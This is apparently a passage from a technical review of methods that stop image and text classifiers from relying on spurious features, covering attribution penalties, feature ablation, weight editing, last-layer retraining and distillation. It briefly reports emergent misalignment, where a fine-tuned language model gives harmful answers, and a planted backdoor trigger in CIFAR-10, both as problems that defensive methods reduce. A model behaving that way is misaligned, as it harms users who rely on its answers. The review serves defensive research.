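Yang (2026), in *Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification*, an undergraduate thesis at Brown University, uses them in a method called R4RR. The user supplies a word for the object, such as "bird", and a list of words for likely backgrounds. A system built on the vision-language model CLIP then produces a map of the object for every training image. R4RR penalises the difference between this map and the classifier's own class activation map, a close relative of Grad-CAM. The method first converts both maps into distributions over image positions u, so that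 each sums to one. The penalty is

λ Σ_u P(u) · log( P(u) / Q(u) )

where P is the map from the description and Q is the classifier's. It is zero when the maps agree and large when the classifier's map gives little weight to the object. Training begins with classification alone and adds the penalty later.

The table shows accuracy on the worst group, averaged over five runs. Waterbirds-95 is an easier version of Waterbirds-100 in which 5% of the training birds appear on the "wrong" background. RedMeat contains photographs of five meat dishes, with noisy training images and cleaner test images. For Decoy MNIST and RedMeat, the groups are the classes. GALS is an earlier method that also gets its maps from a vision-language model but uses them in a gradient penalty. AFR doesn't use attributions and instead retrains the last layer with more weight on examples that the ordinary network predicts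 poorly.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | GALS | AFR | R4RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 0.0% | 26.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% |
| Waterbirds-95 | 71.2% | 76.0% | 90.4% | 87.1% |
| Waterbirds-100 | 40.3% | 57.2% | 38.4% | 84.8% |
| RedMeat | 48.0% | 57.0% | 58.2% | 60.9% |

When the training data contained some exceptions, AFR did better than R4RR and needed no maps. Without exceptions, AFR had no examples to emphasise, and R4RR did much better. On RedMeat, R4RR's lead was smaller than the variation between runs. A linear classifier on CLIP's own features had higher average accuracy on that dataset than R4RR (76.6% compared with 73.2%), although its accuracy on the worst group was lower.

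Yang also tested where the improvement came from. On Waterbirds-100, using R4RR's maps in GALS's gradient penalty gave a worst-group accuracy of 40.9%, about the same as ordinary training. Using one set of GALS's maps with R4RR's training procedure gave 76.2%. The way the penalty works therefore mattered more than the quality of the maps. Timing mattered too, as applying the penalty from the start reduced accuracy from 84.8% to 63.4%. Inverting 15% of the maps, so that they highlighted the background, lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point.

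The vision-language model did not discover the spurious features in these experiments. For Decoy MNIST, the background words included "corner" and "patch", so whoever chose them already knew about the squares. For Waterbirds, the words described land and water scenery. R4RR users don't have to draw masks, but they still have to know what the classifier should look at.

Yang chose among 50 settings for each method using the Waterbirds validation images, which show each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds. Many of the earlier experiments also used shifted data to choose settings.

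### Switching off internal features

Some spurious features are hard to mark in the input. A biography can reveal a person's gender through pronouns, a first name or the name of a college, and nobody could list every such clue. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore look for the feature inside the network.

They use sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to rewrite a language model's internal activations in terms of more interpretable parts. An activation vector h becomes

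h = Σ_i a_i v_i + b + ε

Each v_i is a fixed direction, which Marks and colleagues call a feature, and a_i measures how active that feature is. For any given text, most a_i are zero. The vector b is constant, and ε is the part the autoencoder fails to capture, which here accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. People can often describe what a feature responds to, such as text about women.

The task was to tell professors from nurses, using short biographies and a linear classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small language model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. Nothing in these data indicates whether the labels refer to profession or gender, so the information has to come from a person. The procedure, called SHIFT, has four steps:

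1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss ℓ would change if one switched off each feature. The estimate is −a_i times the average of ∂ℓ/∂a_i at ten points between 0 and a_i. Apart from the sign, this is integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, applied to an internal feature.
2. Keep the features with the largest estimated effects. In this experiment there were 67.
3. Have a person read texts that strongly activate each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant.
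4. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs. One can then train the classifier further on the original data to recover lost accuracy.

The table gives results on a test set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender column shows how often the predictions matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. Concept bottleneck probing is an alternative that classifies a text by its similarity to a list of named concepts.

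| Method | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons selected using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features selected using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
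| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With further training, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any labels that separate profession from gender. Choosing features by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them with gender labels. The autoencoder features were also essential, because Marks and colleagues could interpret almost none of the individual neurons, and removing neurons worked much less well even with gender labels.

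Unlike a penalised feature, a feature fixed at zero cannot affect the output. Information about gender could still reach the classifier through other features or through ε, but the gender figure of 52.0% suggests that little of it did.

The attributions served only to shortlist features for a person to read, since each autoencoder has 64 features for every dimension of the activation it rewrites, far too many to read in full. No baseline built the shortlist without attributions, for example by ranking the features by how much their average activation differs between the two groups of biographies. Until someone tries this, the experiment is good evidence for removing interpretable features but weaker evidence for using attributions to find them.

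The test was also favourable, because the model was small, there was one dataset, and the people judging the features knew which bias they had built into the data. The method also needs autoencoders for the model, and people can't interpret whatever those autoencoders miss. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) rebuilt the circuit for the biography classifier with autoencoders fine-tuned to capture rarer concepts.

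Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes unwanted directions during the fine-tuning of a language model. For an unwanted direction u of length one, it replaces each activation h with

h − (h · u) u

which leaves nothing along u. Fine-tuning then has to reduce the loss without using that direction. This step involves no attributions. They can help only beforehand, in choosing which directions to remove, for example by ranking autoencoder features as SHIFT does. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, can also supply candidates and uses no attributions. With either method, a person has to interpret the candidates.

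Their best-known test concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method reduced such answers about tenfold compared with ordinary fine-tuning, without harming performance on the fine-tuning task. This result supports removing concepts during training, but it supports using attributions only if attributions were used to select the directions.

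### Editing a trained network

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, correct a trained network by changing the weights of selected layers. They need at least one image x̃ that contains the spurious feature and a copy x without it. For skin photographs, they made the copies by hand, covering each coloured patch with skin from elsewhere in the picture.

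Their method treats a layer's weight matrix W as a memory that maps an input k to an output v = Wk. The edit replaces W with

W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Here k* is the layer's input when the network processes x̃. The vector Λ is chosen to move the layer's output for k* towards its output for the cleaned image. The matrix C summarises the layer's other inputs and helps the edit preserve their outputs.

The method uses attributions to choose which layer to edit. For each layer, it computes integrated gradients along the path from x̃ to x. By completeness, these add up to f(x) − f(x̃) in every layer, which makes the layers comparable. The method then combines the attributions with the direction of the possible edit, C⁻¹k*, into a score for each layer, and edits the layer with the largest score. It repeats this until the predictions for x and x̃ are close enough or overall accuracy has fallen too far.

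The table shows, in percentage points, how much higher accuracy was on images with the spurious feature than on images without it. A-ClArC is an earlier method that adds a module to the network to compensate for the feature. Fine-tuning and A-ClArC used 20 cleaned images. The edits used one cleaned image for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and ten for the skin lesions.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Skin lesions |
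|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.6 | 10.4 | 26.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 10.7 | 10.4 | 11.5 |
| A-ClArC | 2.6 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Editing the last layer only | 2.2 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| Editing layers chosen by attributions | 1.9 | 4.2 | 1.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from the editing itself. Choosing layers by their attributions reduced the difference by a further 0.4 to 3 points compared with always editing the last layer. That gain may overstate the value of the attributions, because the full method can also edit several layers in turn. The pattern was similar for a backdoor, a trigger planted in training images to force a wrong label. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 99.9% of the time before correction, 2.6% after editing the last layer and 1.3% after editing the chosen layers.

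Similar accuracy on the two sets of images is the right goal only if the lesions in both are equally hard to classify. After the edit, accuracy on skin lesion images with patches fell from 87.5% to 62.5%, while accuracy on images without patches barely changed, from 61.5% to 61.0%. The patched lesions are probably easier to classify, as the results of Rieger and colleagues suggested, so the edit may also have removed some accuracy that didn't depend on the patches.

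## Whether the penalty changes what the network relies on

An attribution penalty acts directly on attributions and only indirectly on accuracy. It is meant to make the network rely less on a spurious feature, and thereby improve accuracy on shifted data. But the feature's attribution can fall without the network relying on it any less, and accuracy can improve for some other reason.

### How the penalty can fall while reliance stays

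Suppose a network's output depends on a spurious feature x through f(x) = tanh(5x), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The gradient is

5 · (1 − tanh²(5x))

If x is always −1 or 1, the gradient is about 0.0009 on every example. But moving x from −1 to 1 takes the output from −0.9999 to 0.9999, which reverses the prediction. The squared gradient is below one millionth, so even with λ = 1,000, the penalty adds less than 0.001 to the loss. The logarithm in the 2017 gradient penalty doesn't help, because it only corrects for a flat final probability, and here the score itself is flat.

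The penalty can even lead training to this state. A network that starts as tanh(x) has a gradient of 0.42 at x = ±1. Multiplying the weight by five reduces that gradient to 0.0009 but makes the output depend more strongly on x.

The second failure doesn't require any curvature. Take the linear model from the two-feature example, where x₁ is informative and x₂ is spurious, and add a third feature x₃ that always equals x₂. If the mask marks only x₂, training minimises on average

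(1 − w₁ − w₂ − w₃)² + 0.25·w₁² + λ·w₂²

The weights (0, 0, 1) make every term zero, so they are the best solution however large λ is. The model is right on every training example and wrong on every shifted one, as it would be without the penalty. The attribution of x₂ is perfectly faithful, since changing x₂ alone has no effect. The penalty fails because the mask leaves out x₃, the copy of x₂.

A better attribution method would detect the dependence in the tanh example, but no attribution method can make up for an incomplete mask. Real data seldom contains exact copies of a feature, but it often contains partial ones, such as the pronouns and first name in a biography.

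### Training on altered inputs

A gradient penalty can flatten the network's output around each training example but leave it free to vary between examples. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) shows this with two-dimensional points whose vertical coordinate is irrelevant. With the 2017 penalty and no weight decay, the boundary between the classes was vertical near the training points but curved overall. Adding strong weight decay straightened it.

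They also give a theoretical argument based on Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions with a length scale that sets how quickly the functions vary. They fix the gradient with respect to the irrelevant feature at zero at every training point, and ask how much the fitted function still changes when that feature moves by δ. The change is proportional to δ times the average of 1/(length scale)², so it is small only if the functions are very smooth. The proof relies on approximations and doesn't determine the sign of its hidden constants, so it is better read as a scaling argument than a strict bound. If it is right, gradient penalties need strong weight decay to keep the function smooth, which also restricts how the network can use the relevant features.

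Heo and colleagues therefore use the mask without any attributions. They train the network to give the correct label even when someone changes the marked features:

ℓ(f(x), y) + α · max ℓ(f(x + m ⊙ ε), y)

The mask m is 1 for irrelevant features, ⊙ multiplies feature by feature, and the maximum is over all changes ε of at most κ per feature. In the tanh example, κ = 2 can change x = 1 into x = −1, where the loss is large, so training has to remove the dependence. With κ = 0.5, the output stays above 0.98 and the dependence would remain.

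Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so the researchers tried three approximations. The first averages the loss over random changes. The second searches for the worst change by following the gradient for seven steps. The third, interval bound propagation, passes the lowest and highest possible values of each feature through the network layer by layer, which gives a range that contains every possible output.

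The table gives accuracy on the worst group, averaged over three runs. In this version of the decoy digits, the misleading part fills half the image and switches sides at random. The leaves are the sugar beet images that Schramowski and colleagues studied, with the test backgrounds replaced by an average colour.

| Training | Decoy digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
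| GroupDRO | 28.1% | 58.0% | 58.5% |
| 2017 gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| CDEP | 10.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
| Random changes | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Worst-case search | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Interval bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Search and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

Worst-case search beat both attribution penalties on all three datasets without using attributions. But the gradient penalty was very useful on the digits when combined with either method. Heo and colleagues explain this by the number of irrelevant pixels. Suppose D spurious features all equal the label, and one relevant feature equals the label plus noise of variance 0.25. If training adds random noise of variance 1 to each spurious feature, the best linear model gives the relevant feature a weight of 4/(D + 4). This weight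 falls from 0.8 with one spurious feature to 0.04 with a hundred, because averaging a hundred noisy copies removes most of the noise, and the average then predicts the label better than the relevant feature does. A penalty on the gradient limits all of these weights directly.

Heo and colleagues also measured reliance on spurious features directly, by adding noise to the spurious regions of photographs. The photographs came from six classes of Salient ImageNet, a collection with masks for relevant and spurious regions.

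| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy with noise in spurious regions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.4% | 87.5% | 8.9 |
| 2017 gradient penalty | 88.3% | 82.2% | 6.1 |
| Worst-case search | 93.8% | 90.2% | 3.6 |
| Search and gradient penalty | 94.6% | 93.8% | 0.8 |

The gradient penalty reduced reliance a little, but it lowered accuracy so much that the network did worse than the ordinary network even on the noisy images. Adding the penalty to worst-case search reduced reliance further and slightly raised accuracy.

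On the leaf images, the gradient penalty stops working when the background noise is strong. With mild noise, worst-group accuracy was 66.1% with the penalty alone and 67.2% with search and penalty together. With the strongest noise, it fell to 34.8% with the penalty alone and 50.8% with both. This is what one would expect if the penalty makes a network insensitive only to small changes around the training images.

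The skin-lesion results are harder to interpret. On lesions without a patch, the gradient penalty raised accuracy for benign lesions from 55.9% to 67.1% but lowered it for malignant ones from 79.6% to 63.2%, so the average fell from 67.8% to 65.2%. With search and penalty combined, the average was 70.0%. An ordinary network can treat the absence of a patch as a sign of cancer, so a network that relies less on patches should call more of these lesions benign. But raising the threshold for predicting cancer would also do this, without changing how much the network relies on patches.

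Heo and colleagues also covered the patches with the image's average colour. This lowered accuracy on those benign lesions from 99.0% to 62.2% for the network trained with worst-case search, and from 98.5% to 81.6% for the one trained with interval bounds. So both networks probably still relied on the patches, although the results varied by about 17 points between runs. The comparison doesn't include networks trained ordinarily or with the gradient penalty alone, so it doesn't show how much reliance either method had removed.

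### Penalising the steepest nearby gradient

Another remedy keeps the attribution penalty but applies it to a whole neighbourhood of each example. Ghitu, Piratla and Wicker (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, minimise

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

where ∇f is the input gradient and the maximum is over all changes ξ smaller than ε. If the gradient on the marked features is at most δ throughout this neighbourhood, moving those features by up to ε can't change the output by more than δ · ε. Within that distance, a low attribution does guarantee low reliance.

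The guarantee is useful only if the neighbourhood includes the values the feature will take. In the tanh example, the largest gradient within a radius of 0.5 around x = 1 is 0.13, while a radius of 1 includes the function's steepest point, where the gradient is 5. The guarantee also covers only marked features, so it does not stop the network from relying on an unmarked copy of one.

Ghitu and colleagues approximate the maximum by sampling, gradient search or interval bounds. Sampling and gradient search can miss the steepest point. Interval bounds always account for it, but they become too loose to be useful in large networks. The table gives worst-group accuracy. DecoyDERM adds coloured corner patches to skin images. In the film reviews, one planted name begins every positive training review and another begins every negative one.

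| Training | Decoy digits | DecoyDERM | Film reviews | Skin lesions | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4% | 48.4% | 0.1% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| 2017 gradient penalty | 85.4% | 68.3% | 64.7% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| Interval bounds and 2017 penalty | 88.1% | 70.1% | – | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| New penalty, sampling | 88.9% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| New penalty, search | 89.5% | 70.5% | 83.0% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
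| New penalty, interval bounds | 94.7% | 78.1% | – | 71.5% | 82.3% |

They report 20% fewer misclassifications than the best earlier methods. With the best of the three versions for each dataset, average errors were 24% to 57% lower than with the combination of interval bounds and the 2017 penalty. But no version was best on every dataset, so a user would have to choose one. On the skin lesions, the best version made only 8% fewer errors on average than the 2017 penalty applied to smoothed gradients. The spread between runs was sometimes very large, such as 29 points for the sampling version on the leaves.

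Ghitu and colleagues also tested how the number and quality of the masks affect the result. On the decoy digits, the interval version kept its accuracy until they had removed every mask. Inaccurate masks did more damage than missing ones. Enlarged masks were the most harmful because they covered part of the digit or lesion and so penalised relevant features. Shifted and misplaced masks also lowered accuracy, while masks that were too small made little difference. They conclude that annotators should put quality before quantity. The results also suggest that annotators who are unsure of a boundary should mark too little rather than too much.

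They acknowledge that making a network rely less on one spurious feature can make it rely more on another, as in the example with the copied feature. They reply that the fault lies in how spurious features are identified, not in the penalty. That is fair to the method, but users still cannot be sure that a mask is complete.

### When only the guided attribution changes

In text classification, annotators usually mark the words that should matter, and the penalty pushes the attributions towards those words. Researchers had found that this improved accuracy on text from other sources, and they thought it did so by making the network rely more on the marked words. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested this explanation by computing attributions with methods other than those used in the penalty.

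They trained a language model, BigBird-RoBERTa, to tell positive from negative film reviews. It processes text in layers, and in each layer, attention weights determine how much each word draws on the others. One version of the penalty used only the top layer's attention weights, while another used attention rollout, which combines the weights of all layers.

They also trained models under a strict constraint in place of the usual weighted sum. Training minimised the classification loss subject to

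L_expl ≤ b

where L_expl measures the mismatch with the annotators' words and b is close to the lowest value it can reach. This shows what happens when the network has to satisfy the penalty almost completely.

The table shows how well the attributions agreed with the annotators. Each figure is the percent chance that a marked word scored higher than an unmarked one, so 50 means no agreement. ALTI and DecompX are methods that follow information through all the layers.

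| Attribution method used for checking | Ordinary training | Usual penalty on top-layer attention | Strict constraint on top-layer attention | Strict constraint on rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 87.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 28.2 | 89.1 |
| Input times gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 68.3 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 56.8 | 81.3 |

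The usual penalty on top-layer attention changed the top layer's scores dramatically but hardly changed most of the others. The network could satisfy the penalty by changing its last layer while the lower layers continued to use other words. The usual penalty on rollout barely changed even the rollout scores, because a penalty strong enough to change them would have raised the classification loss. Only the strict constraints on rollout and on input times gradient, which both account for all layers, changed the attributions under every attribution method.

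The models that seemed to rely more on the marked words made worse predictions. Averaged over four other collections of reviews, F1 was 90.1% after ordinary training and 91.0% with the usual penalty on top-layer attention. It was only 88.1% with the strict constraint on rollout and 82.0% with the constraint on input times gradient. The usual penalty therefore helped slightly, but probably not by making the models rely more on the marked words. Much of the gain came from fewer training runs generalising badly.

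This is good evidence against judging a penalty by the attribution it optimises. It is weaker evidence against using annotators' words at all, because the strict constraint is an extreme setting, and a moderate shift towards those words might still help. Ferreira and colleagues suggest regularising only selected layers, or letting the model learn which annotations to use. They tested only one model on one task, and they inferred what it relied on from several attribution methods instead of testing this by deleting or replacing words.

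### Gains from the wrong masks

Even if a penalty changes what the network relies on, something else may cause the improvement in accuracy. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested this by using the wrong masks in penalties for visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a photograph.

Models that answer questions about images often guess from the question alone. If "two" is the most common answer to "how many" in the training data, a model can do well by always answering "two". This works less well on the benchmark VQA-CPv2, where the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. Two methods, HINT and SCR, try to make models use the image more. HINT ranks image regions by the gradient of the correct answer's probability and penalises the model when this ranking differs from people's.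 SCR penalises the model when an unimportant region has more influence on the correct answer than an important one.

Shrestha and colleagues trained both methods with correct and incorrect information about which regions mattered. The baseline's test accuracy was 40.1%.

| Regions marked as important | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Those chosen by people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| The opposite ones | 48.0% | 49.2% |
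| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn after every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between the rows were not statistically significant. The variants trained on correct and incorrect regions also got the same questions right or wrong about 90% of the time.

The gain of 8 to 9 points therefore didn't depend on correct information about the image. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% to between 70% and 76%, and Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the penalties worked by making the model rely less on which answers were common in training. To test this, they replaced the penalty with a term that pushed the scores of all answers, including the correct one, towards zero. Test accuracy reached 48.9% when they applied this term to 1% of the training examples. On the original dataset, where the common answers are the same in training and test, HINT and SCR reduced accuracy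 from 64.4% to 61.3%.

When they answered correctly, models trained with the correct regions were more likely than the other variants to give an important region the highest score. But they did so for only 30% of their correct answers with HINT and 20% with SCR.

Defenders of these methods dispute the test. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that many training and test questions depend on visual information missing from the model's input, so no method could learn to base the answer on it. The region labels are also unreliable. In the training set of GQA, another question-answering dataset, matching objects by meaning gives 2.6 relevant objects per question, while matching them by position gives 5.4, so more than half of the objects matched by position are irrelevant. Such errors could hide a benefit of using correct regions instead of random ones,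 but they don't explain why random regions raised accuracy by 8 points.

Better measures of reliance could help settle the dispute. *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (2023) proposes running the model again with only the relevant objects and then with only the irrelevant ones. For each question, the model passes if its answer stays the same in the first case and changes in the second. Unlike a comparison of gradients, this test measures the effect of removing parts of the image.

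It is unclear how far the result applies to other tasks. In visual question answering, the spurious feature is the wording of the question, but the masks mark parts of the image, so even perfect masks don't identify the feature the model should ignore. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiments with decoy squares, where masks could mark the spurious feature, correct masks helped far more than meaningless ones.

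But even with decoy squares, Ghitu and colleagues found that removing masks while leaving weight decay unchanged barely affected the accuracy of the 2017 penalty and other earlier methods. Varying the weight decay did affect it. They suggest that weight decay either provides most of the benefit or is necessary for it. One possible reason is that weight decay favours many small weights over a few large ones, and a digit covers far more pixels than a 4 × 4 square. Their network had a single hidden layer, while Friedrich and colleagues used a convolutional one, so both results may be right. A convincing experiment would tune weight decay separately for each method, including ordinary training.

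### Better maps without better predictions

If the gains come from correct attributions, networks whose attributions match the masks more closely should predict better on shifted data. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tests for this relationship on synthetic images and chest X-rays.

The synthetic task was to tell images with one cross from images with two. A small box in one of the bottom corners revealed the answer in training but always indicated the wrong one in the test. As expected, the networks whose attribution maps focused on the crosses classified the test images better.

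The first X-ray task was to recognise an enlarged heart in images from two hospitals. In training, 90% of the healthy patients came from one hospital and 90% of the sick patients from the other, and this split was reversed in the test. The masks marked the outer parts of the image as irrelevant. The second task was to recognise pneumonia, with a similar correlation between the disease and the direction of the X-ray beam.

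They compared five methods with ordinary training:

- Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the relevant region in every training image.
- ActDiff shows the network both the original and the shuffled image and penalises differences between their internal activations.
- The adversarial method trains a second network to tell these activations apart, and trains the first to prevent this.
- GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the relevant region.
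- The fifth method is the 2017 gradient penalty.

In the table, overlap compares the relevant region with the parts of the image whose removal changes the output most. It is 1 if they match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap.

| Training | Hospital shift: AUC | Hospital shift: overlap | View shift: AUC | View shift: overlap | Pneumonia without shift: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
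| Masked images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| 2017 gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

For the hospital shift, masked training gave the highest AUC and the lowest overlap. For the view shift, ActDiff raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while overlap halved. Across all the training runs on X-rays, Viviano and colleagues found no positive relationship between overlap and AUC. Unfaithful gradients can't entirely explain this result, because the overlap in the table was measured by removing parts of the image. But the removed parts were replaced with black squares, which X-rays don't normally contain.

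The networks may also have found spurious features inside the relevant region. The brightness or sharpness of an image can reveal which hospital took it, and these properties affect the pixels showing the heart as much as those showing the shoulders. A mask can't separate features that occupy the same pixels. Viviano and colleagues make a similar point and warn that their samples were small, their shifts were large and their real data was all medical.

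The experiment was not a strong test of the 2017 penalty. The penalty hardly changed the overlap, so it may have been too weak. The researchers tried values of λ only up to 10, while Ross and colleagues usually needed about 1,000. However, the right value depends on the data and the network. The GradMask results are somewhat better evidence for the penalties, since both overlap and AUC rose with GradMask for the hospital shift.

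When there is no shift, the two gradient penalties barely reduced performance, while ActDiff, adversarial training and masked training reduced it by between 11 and 26 points (last column).

### When useful features suffer too

A penalty can lower the attribution of a spurious feature by making the network less sensitive to everything. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo warned in 2025 that penalties against spurious features can suppress causal features as well. A small example shows how. Suppose a network has to process the informative feature x₁ and the spurious feature x₂ together, so that its output is v · (x₁ + x₂). With the same data as before, training minimises

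(1 − 2v)² + 0.25·v² + λ·v²

and the solution is v = 2/(4.25 + λ). Raising λ from 0 to 10 reduces v from 0.47 to 0.14, so the attribution of x₂ falls by 70%. The attribution of x₁ falls by the same proportion. In the shifted test, the two features cancel except for the noise in x₁, and accuracy is 50% whatever the value of λ.

A real network can usually learn to separate the features, but there are signs that gradient penalties also make it less sensitive to features in general. On the digits with a large decoy, Heo and colleagues compared networks trained with the 2017 penalty and with interval bounds. The typical gradient on the decoy was far smaller with the penalty (0.0023 compared with 6.7). Relative to the gradient on the digit, however, it was about five times larger (0.26 compared with 0.05), because the penalty had also made the network less sensitive to the digit.

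Ghitu and colleagues found something similar for skin lesions. They measured how much the input gradient could vary when the pixels changed slightly. The 2017 penalty reduced this variation more than 200-fold, both inside and outside the patches.

They reply that a better penalty can be more selective. On the decoy digits, their interval version reduced the possible variation in the marked region from about 497 to 0.9, but outside it only from 332 to 39. The 2017 penalty reduced it to 4.4 inside the region and 7.7 outside. The comparison favours their method because the measure uses the same kind of interval bounds that their penalty minimises. The interval version's higher accuracy on the shifted digits is independent evidence that it left more useful features intact.

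### Retraining only the last layer

A network can also stop relying on a spurious feature without a penalty. In 2022 Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed replacing only a trained network's last layer, which combines the features computed by the earlier layers. They train the new layer on balanced data, in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. They claim in their paper's title that this is sufficient for robustness to spurious correlations. For that to be true, the earlier layers must have already learned the relevant features, even if the original last layer made little use of them.

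The two-feature example shows why this can work. Let x₁ and x₂ be the outputs of the earlier layers, and let x₂ be +1 or −1 independently of the label in the balanced data. Training the last layer then minimises on average

(1 − w₁)² + 0.25·w₁² + w₂²

The solution is w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0, the same weights that training with the gradient penalty approaches as λ goes to infinity. If the network also receives x₃, an unmarked copy of x₂, the last term becomes (w₂ + w₃)², and minimizing it makes the effects of the two features cancel out. Balancing the data therefore corrects for a copy that the mask would have missed, without requiring anyone to draw masks or choose λ.

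Heo and colleagues argue that the drawback of balancing groups is that it requires enough examples in which the spurious correlation is weaker or absent, which is often unrealistic in medicine. The skin-lesion collection, for instance, has no malignant lesions with patches. Masks can show where the patches are without such examples.

Heo and colleagues compared their methods with GroupDRO but not with last-layer retraining. The closest comparison is Yang's test of AFR, a form of last-layer retraining. On bird images, AFR beat the attribution penalty when the training data contained some exceptions to the correlation, but not when it contained none.

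The need for balanced data is a weaker objection to retraining the last layer when researchers already have shifted data for choosing λ. Viviano and colleagues chose their settings on validation images with the reversed correlation, and Heo and colleagues did the same for the decoy digits. Researchers could combine such images with ordinary ones to make a balanced set, then train a new last layer on it. A fair comparison would give both methods the same shifted images and count the time spent drawing masks as extra work that the penalty requires.

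## Distilling a network by copying its outputs

Penalties, edits and retrained layers all leave a network that is too large for anyone to read. Distillation instead fits a transparent student to it, and the standard recipe uses only the network's outputs:

1. Collect inputs, with or without true labels.
2. Run the teacher on each input and record its output.
3. Fit a transparent student, such as a short tree, to these pairs.
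4. On fresh inputs, measure the student's fidelity to the teacher and, where true labels exist, its accuracy.

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the third step as

minimise over g in G: L(g, h) + λ · R(g)

where h is the teacher, g the student, G a family of readable models, L the mismatch between the two models' outputs, and R the student's complexity, such as its number of leaves. Here λ sets how much fidelity to give up for a smaller student.

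Someone who only wants an accurate model that people can read could fit the same kind of model directly to the true labels, so distillation is only worthwhile for them if it produces a better model. Someone who wants to understand a particular network needs that network as the teacher, and for them fidelity to it matters more than accuracy.

### Why soft outputs teach more than labels

A hard label names one class, while a network's soft output gives a probability for every class. *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (Liu, Wang and Matwin, 2018) gives the example of a network that assigns a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "dog", 0.1 for "cat", one in a million for "cow" and one in a billion for "car". The hard label is just "dog", but the soft output also shows that this dog looks a little like a cat, and more like a cow than a car.

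Probabilities as small as the last two hardly affect the loss, so a student would learn almost nothing from them. One remedy is to fit the student to the logits z_i, the scores that the network converts into probabilities in its last step. Another is to divide the logits by a temperature T before the conversion:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

With T = 5, the four probabilities become 58%, 37%, 4% and 1%, and the difference between cow and car is large enough to learn from.

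Soft outputs are also less noisy than labels. Suppose 70% of patients of a certain kind have a disease, and ten such patients end up in the same leaf of a tree. The share of sick patients among the ten typically varies by 14 percentage points from sample to sample. If the teacher has learned from the whole dataset to output 0.7 for such patients, the leaf gets the right value even with only ten patients, though it would also copy any error in the teacher's output.

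Liu and colleagues tested this with decision trees in which each node compares one feature with a threshold. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST digits, computed its logits for the training images, and fitted a regression tree to all ten logits at once. At a depth of 10, the tree classified 86.6% of test digits correctly, compared with 84.5% for a tree of the same depth fitted to the labels. On Connect-4, where the task is to predict a board game's outcome from a position, the accuracies were 73.4% and 70.4%. Across both datasets and depths from 6 to 10, the distilled tree was 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points more accurate than the better of two trees fitted to the labels.

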